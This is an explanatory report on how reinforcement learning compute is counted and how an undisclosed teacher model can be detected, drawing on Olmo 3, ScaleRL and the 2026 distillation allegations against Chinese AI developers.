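Many models can train on one synthetic corpus, so developers can spread the compute used to generate it across those models. Rollouts are harder to share because they are useful mainly to the model that generated them, and only for a few updates. After that, the model would answer differently, so the developer has to generate a new batch. A long run can produce tens or hundreds of billions of tokens this way, none of which are in the released weights.

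### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical step. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics questions, 768 in all. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The system then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

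advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Khatri and colleagues leave such groups out of the update, but generating the answers still uses compute.

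Usually, one group of chips generates the answers, while another computes the updates and sends back the new weights. In the arrangement that worked best in the study, the first group keeps generating while new weights arrive, so an answer can begin under one version of the model and end under the next. This reached about the same final performance as the usual arrangement, with less waiting.

### The cost of a rollout token

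Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Some developers also run a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, and penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts this as another forward pass, which adds 2 operations per parameter. Khatri and colleagues don't use a reference model. Wilhelm's *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute for reward models, which is close to zero when a simple program checks the answers.

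Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of a million prompts. That makes 1.6 × 10^11 tokens.

| Operation | Arithmetic | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 2 × 32 billion × 160 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Updating the model | 6 × 32 billion × 160 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Running a reference model | 2 × 32 billion × 160 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Total | 10 × 32 billion × 160 billion | 5.1 × 10^22 |

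Pretraining the same model on 6 trillion tokens takes 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning adds about 4%, whether or not the reference model is counted. If half the answers come from groups that provide no training signal and skip the update, the total falls. Leaving out the reference model, generation's share of the operations then rises from a quarter to two-fifths.

AlphaGo Zero is the historical extreme in the other direction, with about 540 operations of search for every operation of training. Since a forward pass takes roughly a third of the training compute, that ratio implies about 1,600 network passes per move. Erben and colleagues describe a loop in which the search improves on the moves the network suggests, and the network then trains to match the result. A language model would reach the same ratio only if it generated about 1,600 tokens for every token it trained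 on.

### Olmo 3 in hours, energy and operations

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in two main versions. Instruct answers directly, and Think reasons at length before answering. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training stages, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for each. The table covers the 32-billion-parameter Think model, and its FLOP figures come from the token formula. In the preference tuning stage, the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance.

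| Stage | Tokens | H100-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 trillion | 1,050,000 | 1.15 × 10^24 |
| Mid-training on selected data, two runs | 200 billion | 29,100 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Training on longer texts | 50 billion | 23,500 | 9.6 × 10^21 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, two runs | 44 billion | 18,100 | 8.5 × 10^21 |
| Preference tuning | not published | 700 | unknown |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 18.7 billion | 27,400 | 3.6 × 10^21 |
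| Reinforcement learning, generation | not published | 68,500 | 1.2 × 10^21 or more |

The last figure assumes that the trainer used every token the generator wrote. On that assumption, the size of the reinforcement learning relative to pretraining depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 9.1% |
| Data-centre energy | 6.9% |
| FLOP | 0.4% |

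If the generator actually wrote ten times as many tokens as the trainer used, the last figure would still be only 1.4%.

By these numbers, the chips ran at 31% of their peak speed during pretraining and 1.4% during reinforcement learning. The answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768, and a model has to generate them one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the model's weights from memory and do comparatively little arithmetic with them. This probably explains why the generator chips drew about 600 watts, nearly as much as in pretraining, while performing so few operations. The trainer chips drew only 130 to 220 watts because they sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers.

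In the worked example, reinforcement learning took 4% as many operations as pretraining. At Olmo 3's rate of about 5,100 GPU-hours per billion tokens, the example's 160 billion tokens would take 820,000 GPU-hours, or 78% as many as Olmo 3's pretraining. A developer could truthfully describe the same run as a small addition to pretraining by counting operations, or as nearly equal to it by counting GPU-hours.

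Olmo 3's utilisation is low, but not far from what other analysts assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 25% utilisation for pretraining and 5% for reinforcement learning, the 4% in the worked example would become roughly 20% of the hours.

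The Instruct version has the same base model and number of parameters as Think. It trained on only 564 million tokens during reinforcement learning, 1/33 as many as Think, and its separate post-training used 1/17 as much energy.

The table also leaves out most of the compute behind Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning experiments across the whole family took about 1.3 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as the final reinforcement learning runs and more than pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. The institute also used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer to generate training data and filter out prompts that were too easy. Those hours are not comparable with H100-hours, but the estimated emissions were 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the data generation, compared with 647 for all the final training runs together.

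### ScaleRL and the returns to more rollouts

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or American universities, wanted to predict how much a longer reinforcement learning run would improve a model. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They tested design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many GPU-hours for R1-Zero, on slower chips and a much larger model.

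They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out questions that the model answered correctly:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, doubling the compute from Cmid takes the model from half the possible gain to two-thirds, and doubling it again takes it to four-fifths.

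The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the long run, and the second 50,000 followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also matched the results up to 45,000 hours.

The study reports compute in GPU-hours, but its settings allow a rough conversion to FLOP. The long run had 7,400 steps. At the usual 768 answers per step, the model wrote 5.7 million answers. With the usual limit of 14,336 tokens per answer, the total is at most 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under 1% of the pretraining compute of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a GB200's peak is about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the chips would have run at 0.6% of peak. Larger batches or longer answers, which the study tested separately, would raise these figures, but Olmo 3 is clearly not the only case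 in which chips performed far fewer operations than their GPU-hours allowed.

The fitted ceilings complicate the use of rollout compute as a measure of capability. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fits are right, a developer without that change could not score above 0.52, however many answers the model generated. Other choices, such as the order of the questions, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

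A developer might not see the ceiling in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only after more training than most budgets allow. In its experiments, a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fitted about as well. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, and less reliable for coding and planning. The simpler formula must eventually fail, because a score cannot exceed 100%, but it gives a developer more reason to continue mid-run.

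### Grok 4 and other commercial models

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used its 200,000-GPU cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before.

Accounts of the launch differ on what the factor of ten compares. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3. R&D World reported that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed at the launch that Grok 4 used ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model. xAI is unlikely to have known its rivals' totals precisely, so the comparison with Grok 3 is more credible.

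"Pretraining scale" is just as vague. It could refer to the number of chips, the time they ran or the operations they performed, and xAI gives no FLOP, GPU-hour or token counts. If it means equal GPU-hours, reinforcement learning would have used about 1/22 as many operations as pretraining at Olmo 3's speeds, or a fifth as many at the utilisation assumed above (25% for pretraining and 5% for reinforcement learning). xAI also says it made training six times more compute-efficient, but doesn't say whether the tenfold increase includes that gain.

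Khatri and colleagues describe a similar tenfold jump between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. They put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, measured in GPU-hours. Estimating operations from the token count gives a share closer to 0.2%.

The strongest claim from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Digital Applied, a secondary source, reports that Cursor built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

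The amount of reinforcement learning needed to match pretraining depends on whether compute is counted in operations or GPU-hours. For a base model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning at 8 operations per parameter per token would match pretraining in operations after 11 trillion rollout tokens, or about 110 million answers of 100,000 tokens each. Matching it in GPU-hours at Olmo 3's speeds would take about 5 million such answers. The second figure is far more plausible, though even the first would be feasible with a small base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are this long because the model reads files, runs programs and corrects itself before it finishes. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining.

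Small experiments suggest that spending a large share of compute on reinforcement learning can make sense. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger, and the best share could keep rising, level off or fall by that size.

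None of this measures reinforcement learning's share of training compute at the largest laboratories. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs take 10% of the research compute budget at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, but they did not separate reinforcement learning from the rest of those runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and says its efficiency has probably improved a good deal since o1 and o3. For a model whose reinforcement learning compute is undisclosed, an analyst could defend any estimate from under 1% of pretraining compute, as for Olmo 3, to more than 100%, as Cursor reportedly claims.

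### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

If documents are missing, the weights might still hold some evidence. Reinforcement learning changes some of them, and anyone who has the weights from before and after training can subtract one set from the other.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. After reinforcement learning or preference tuning, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights in the models they surveyed were unchanged, and the changes were spread over nearly all layers. Ordinary fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

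The researchers repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced almost the same models, with equal or better test scores, so that small set of weights seems to contain what the model learned.

A sparse change is not specific to reinforcement learning, though:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 86.0% |
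| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Preference tuning | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning on its own selected answers | 91.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | Preference tuning on unfamiliar text | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text | 6.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that how much adjustment a model needs depends mostly on how close the training text is to what the model would have written anyway. A model trained on its own answers needs little adjustment, whichever method the developer uses.

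Much of the sparsity also comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight are lost in this format. A weight of 0.5, for example, has to move by roughly 0.002 before the stored number changes. Reinforcement learning uses very small steps to stay stable, often around a millionth, so such a weight might need about two thousand steps in the same direction. The trainer can keep a more precise copy in which the small steps add up, but developers normally release the rounded one. The paper cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when all of training runs at 32-bit precision.

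*The Path Not Taken* (2025) proposes a theory, summarised in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), that combines the effects of rounding, the small steps and the structure that pretraining has already given the weights. It also repeated the comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning with a measure that adjusts for bfloat16's rounding. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but its range is much wider than in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey.

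*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a different threshold, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in its part of the network. By this measure, no weights changed in a full reinforcement learning run on a 14-billion-parameter model. The number of changed weights therefore depends on the chosen threshold and number format.

### Why so much compute leaves so small a mark

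Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers an explanation based on information. When a model trains on written text, every token provides information. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so the only outside information is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is, and about half a bit on average if the model is right only one time in ten.

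By this count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. The 16 million answers in the worked example take 5 × 10^22 FLOP but carry at most 2 megabytes, while the model takes up 64 gigabytes in bfloat16. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage capacity per token of its pretraining text.

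Thinking Machines tested the prediction with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. If reinforcement learning teaches a model so few bits, a tiny add-on should be able to hold them. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on they tried had 3 million parameters and did as well as training all 8 billion. Add-ons of different sizes also matched full training when they used a Qwen3 model and a larger, harder set of problems. *TinyLoRA* reports 91% accuracy on school mathematics after training just 13 parameters of a Qwen model. That model already knew how to follow instructions, and the training may mostly have brought out skills it had.

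One bit per answer is a simplification, since a reward with partial marks carries more, as does a teacher's score for every token. But the visible change need not grow with the compute, because making every answer ten times longer multiplies the operations by at least ten without adding any bits to the reward.

### Detecting a run and measuring it

Reinforcement learning therefore does leave a trace. An observer who has the model from just before the run can see that the weights changed, and if only a small share of them did, that suggests the model trained on text similar to its own output. This narrows down how the model was trained but doesn't settle it, because preference tuning and fine-tuning on selected answers leave similar patterns with far fewer rollouts, or none.

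Many developers release only the base model and the finished one. If fine-tuning on other text came in between, it will have changed nearly all the weights, and comparing the two models won't isolate the sparse changes from reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether it had reinforcement learning either. DeepSeek's small distilled models write long chains of reasoning, although DeepSeek never trained them by reinforcement learning.

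Estimating how long a run lasted is even harder. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the checkpoints of one run and found that the share of unchanged weights fell, then settled near 80%. R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps, yet 86% of its weights were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that more weights change as training continues, so one could probably tell which of two checkpoints from the same run came later. Different runs are harder to compare because step size and number format also affect how many weights change.

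The total distance the weights move is no more helpful. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two models through 960 steps of reinforcement learning and found that most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400. The movement then levelled off, though each later step still needed a full batch of new answers.

Even an exact count of steps would not be enough to calculate the compute. A step might use 4 answers per question or 64, and the answers might average 1,000 tokens or 30,000. Two runs with the same number of steps and questions could then differ in compute by a factor of nearly 500, before counting any answers the developer generated and threw away.

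## Looking for an undisclosed teacher from outside

Fine-tuning on another company's model output leaves an even less specific trace in the weights than reinforcement learning does. Evidence of a teacher has to come from the teacher's owner, the student's behaviour or the student's developer. When American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers in 2026 of training on closed American models, they relied mostly on evidence from the models' owners.

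### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. The later counts in the table come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, in which Anthropic accuses more companies.

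| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
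| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Most of the February exchanges concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning, having it grade answers against a set of criteria. The training data for a student model trained that way may contain no text written by Claude.

Anthropic identified the companies from its own records, mainly request metadata, and in some cases from information other companies shared. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips.

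Even the teacher's owner may not have a reliable count of exchanges. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier allegation of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba would have had to average at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July for both that figure and September's 151 million to be complete. This is possible because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but the first count may have missed some exchanges.

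None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, according to Just Security. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, for its new Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and added that distillation is common in both countries. CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, calls this the Chinese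 government's first direct response to the accusations about K3.

The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" since late 2024. They recommend that American developers share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

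The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these can't have affected that figure. They came out more than six months after the original V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which did exist in time to contribute to the originals.

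### The compute behind the exchanges

Anthropic publishes neither Claude's size nor the length of the exchanges, so any estimate of the generation compute needs assumptions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about length. Claude Opus 4.5's answers averaged about 1,800 words on one set of mathematical questions and 2,800 on another, and Opus 4.6's averaged 1,400 and 1,650. The table assumes 3,000 tokens per exchange and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters that Anthropic trained on 20 trillion tokens. That training would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

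| Alleged exchanges | Tokens | Generation compute | Relative to training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 450 million | 9 × 10^19 | 1/130,000 |
| Moonshot, February | 10 billion | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1/5,900 |
| MiniMax, February | 39 billion | 7.8 × 10^21 | 1/1,500 |
| Alibaba, September | 450 billion | 9.1 × 10^22 | 1/130 |

The last column doesn't depend on the guess about Claude's size. The compute for generation and for training is proportional to the number of parameters, so the ratio is the generated tokens divided by three times the training tokens.

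Input is a bigger problem because a coding assistant may read long files before it writes a few lines. With 30,000 tokens of input per exchange, every figure in the table would be eleven times higher, and Alibaba's exchanges would have taken 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8% of the teacher's training compute. The increase would be smaller if Anthropic stored and reused its processing of repeated text, as model providers often do.

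The generation compute adds little to the student's total. Kimi K2's update compute was about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Moonshot's February exchanges would add less than 0.1% to it, or under 1% with the long inputs. Adding the teacher's training compute would multiply K2's total by five.

The same holds for the dollar figure. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, DeepSeek's February exchanges would have cost about $11,000, or 0.2% of V3's $5.576 million training cost. DeepSeek may have used far more data from other companies' models, but buying a teacher's answers costs much less than training the teacher.

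### Names and phrasing

The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. In testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood (2026) argued that the distillation behind DeepSeek's V3 was so extensive that the model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. But the OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining web pages could also explain this. A model trained on enough pages where an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may do the same, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request. The test also misses careful distillers, who can use a text search to remove a teacher's name from the training data.

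Comparing the wording of answers needs more work but no access to the weights. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify a student's teacher from its summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Counting shared runs of words was unreliable. Sequences of parts of speech, such as an article, two adjectives and a noun, worked better because students tended to copy the ones their teachers preferred. The method assumes that the teacher is on a list of candidates. If it isn't, the best match will be wrong. Two candidates that learned from the same web text or from each other may also be hard to tell apart.

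Rawat and colleagues found the same weakness in word matching. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that improved. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
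|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of words | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Probability the student gives to a teacher's answers | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in that probability since an earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Comparing the student with an earlier version

The successful method in the last row uses an older model from the same family, called the reference. An auditor collects answers from each candidate teacher and measures how well the student and the reference predict them:

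score = reference's loss on the answer − student's loss on the answer

Suppose the reference model's loss is 0.90 on R1's answers and 0.45 on Llama's, while the student's is 0.60 and 0.40. The student predicts Llama's answers better only because they are easier for any model to predict. Subtracting the student's loss from the reference's gives R1 a score of 0.30 and Llama a score of 0.05, so R1 is the more likely teacher.

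The auditor doesn't need the teacher's weights or the original training questions. Rawat and colleagues trained students on one set of mathematical questions, and the method stayed accurate when they tested those students with a different set, or even with programming questions. They also tried it on seven publicly released models known to have learned from R1, and it picked R1 from ten candidates every time. Six of the seven were DeepSeek's own distilled models.

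Those tests assume that one of the candidates is the teacher, but an auditor usually has to decide first whether there was a teacher. To decide this, the researchers required the top candidate's lead over the runner-up to exceed a threshold, which they set using models with known teachers. They tested each of the 19 students on two sets of questions, each time both with the true teacher among the candidates and with it removed, for a total of 76 cases.

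| How they set the threshold | Correct cases | Students with a wrong teacher named after the true one was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Using other students, including some with the same teacher | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
| Using only students of other teachers | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |

The second row is closer to a real investigation of a new closed model. Random guessing would get 38 of 76 right on average. Some teachers are also easier to detect than others. The method detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama, which doesn't write out long reasoning. With a threshold based on other students of R1, it detected six of the seven public models and named no false teachers.

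Three practical conditions limit the method further:

- The reference has to resemble the student. With GPT-OSS as the teacher of an instruction-tuned Llama student, accuracy was 100% with an instruction-tuned reference and 0% with a base model.
- A developer can ask the teacher for answers in an unusual format. One such format cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, and showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's style brought it back only to 75%.
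- The auditor needs the teacher's reasoning if the student trained on it. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero.

The last condition matters most for the allegations about Claude. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, to make the answers less useful for distillation. If a student learned from the full reasoning, an outside auditor who had only the summaries would probably fail to recognise the teacher.

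An auditor also learns almost nothing about compute from this method. In one test the true teacher ranked first after the student had trained on 32 answers, and it stayed first until the end of training. At 2,048 tokens each, 32 answers from the 405-billion-parameter teacher in the worked example would take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP to generate, while the trillion tokens in that example took 8.1 × 10^23. An auditor could get the same result for a student trained on either amount, although the trillion tokens took 15 million times as much compute to generate.

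### Three disputed cases

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed teachers. The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025. Rawat and colleagues used its November 2024 preview as the reference, and R1, released between the two, ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. The release dates and the close match between reference and student both support the suspicion that QwQ-32B was trained on R1's outputs.

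For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, so the comparison also reflects everything else that changed between two generations of models. The researchers added a second test for o1, which uses unusual typographic characters more often than other models. They measured how much better R1 predicted o1's answers in their original form than with those characters replaced by plain codes, and found a gap of 0.94. The gap was 0.06 to 0.07 in student models they had deliberately trained on o1's answers, and 0.04 in one Gemma model with no known link to o1. R1's gap was more than ten times as large as the one real distillation produced in their own tests, which may be largely due to the poor reference. It could also come from the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data.

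GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weights model, is the weakest case. It has no close predecessor with public weights, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but if both had learned from o1, GPT-OSS might resemble them because OpenAI trained it on o1's output too. The researchers call all three cases preliminary. One researcher works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

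### Evidence inside the weights

With both models' weights, an auditor can test whether one descends from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open models in pairs and correctly identified every pair that shared a starting point. Two models trained from different random starting weights arrange their internal units differently, while a fine-tuned copy keeps most of the original arrangement. The test gives the exact probability of such a match arising by chance, and overlapping training data doesn't cause false positives. However, the test can't detect training on another model's outputs. A model trained from scratch on a trillion tokens of Claude's output would correctly count as independent of Claude, because none of its weights were copied.

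Other researchers look for marks that distillation itself leaves. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. According to Rawat and colleagues, it covers image models and works by generating artificial inputs and scoring how the models respond. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) proposes that a mixture-of-experts student inherits the teacher's routing patterns (which subnetworks handle which tokens) along with its answers, so that similar routing is a sign of distillation. Outsiders can't directly inspect the routing in closed models like Claude. Two models that share a base would presumably also route similarly, even if neither taught the other.

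A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would find in its output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

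The effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models, but it did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why shared starting weights matter. If a teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting weights, training the student slightly on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

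An auditor could therefore look for a teacher's odd preferences in a student built on the same base, even if the developer had filtered the text carefully. A match wouldn't prove distillation, because both models could have inherited the preference from the base. Claude and Kimi share no known base, so any trait that passes between them probably has to be in the text itself. The same is true of the worked example, since models with 8 and 405 billion parameters can't start from the same weights.

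### Scores that are too good for the declared compute

A score that is unusually high for the declared compute may point to an undisclosed teacher. A regulator might also try to calculate the missing compute from the score, by entering the model's size and results into a formula for ordinary training and solving for the number of training tokens.

Small errors in the loss change the result a lot. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, Busbridge and colleagues' formula for ordinary training gives a loss of 1.90. A loss 1% higher corresponds to about 0.63 trillion tokens, and a loss 1% lower to about 1.74 trillion, so the estimate of update compute could range from 3.0 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This range assumes the developer used the same kind of text and training method as the study.

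Benchmark scores are worse guides than loss because they depend so much on the subject. Phi-4, for example, beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science but did far worse on short factual questions, so an estimate from the first test would put its compute above GPT-4o's and an estimate from the second far below. Training on material close to a test also raises scores. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) found that Olmo 3's training data includes material derived from IFEval, an instruction-following test that Olmo 3's developers also used to evaluate the model.

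Even a perfect estimate would show how much compute an ordinary developer needs to reach the same score, not how much the teacher's developer used. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter teacher with the most training improved its student's benchmark results less than one trained with a tenth of the compute. Anyone estimating the teachers' compute from their students' scores would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

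Just Security says the February disclosures show that Chinese developers' apparent efficiency didn't come from engineering alone. That is plausible for what the models can do after post-training, and a hidden teacher might help explain V3's scores. But it isn't needed to explain V3's pretraining compute, because the pretraining hours match the model's size and token count.

### What developers disclose

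Apart from the training summaries that European law requires, developers mostly decide what to publish about their teachers. The 13 AI companies scored in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers lead, averaged 40 points out of 100. The previous year's average was 58, though the companies and criteria were different. Training data, including synthetic data, and training compute were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

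Good documentation helps, but it takes a lot of work to follow. Adhikesaven and colleagues built a system that uses an AI agent to read papers, model pages and code, trace which models and datasets went into a release, and then repeat the process for each of those. For four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. The developers didn't know about some of them. The fine-tuning data of DR Tulu, a research assistant model, led back through another dataset to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

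The researchers count only dependencies that somebody has declared, so they call the result a lower bound. They also warn against comparing developers by the number of dependencies found, because a secretive company can appear to have none. They think that using a model to filter, rewrite or generate training text leaves such slight traces in the weights that this use may be impossible to identify without disclosure.

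Compute estimates can also remain uncertain when the teacher is known. Microsoft named GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher, but the estimate of the compute used to generate Phi-4's synthetic data still spans a factor of about 200.

A developer can disclose its teacher models without knowing which other models' outputs those teachers were trained on. The report on the K2-Horizon models lists Kimi K3 among the models that generated their fine-tuning data. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, K2-Horizon learned indirectly from Claude, even if its developers never queried Claude themselves.

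## What the European Union's guidelines count

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market for information, including whether the model had a teacher, which an outside auditor has to infer. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission told these companies how to calculate training compute. The annex gives two definitions of training compute, one for each of the thresholds that determine a company's duties.

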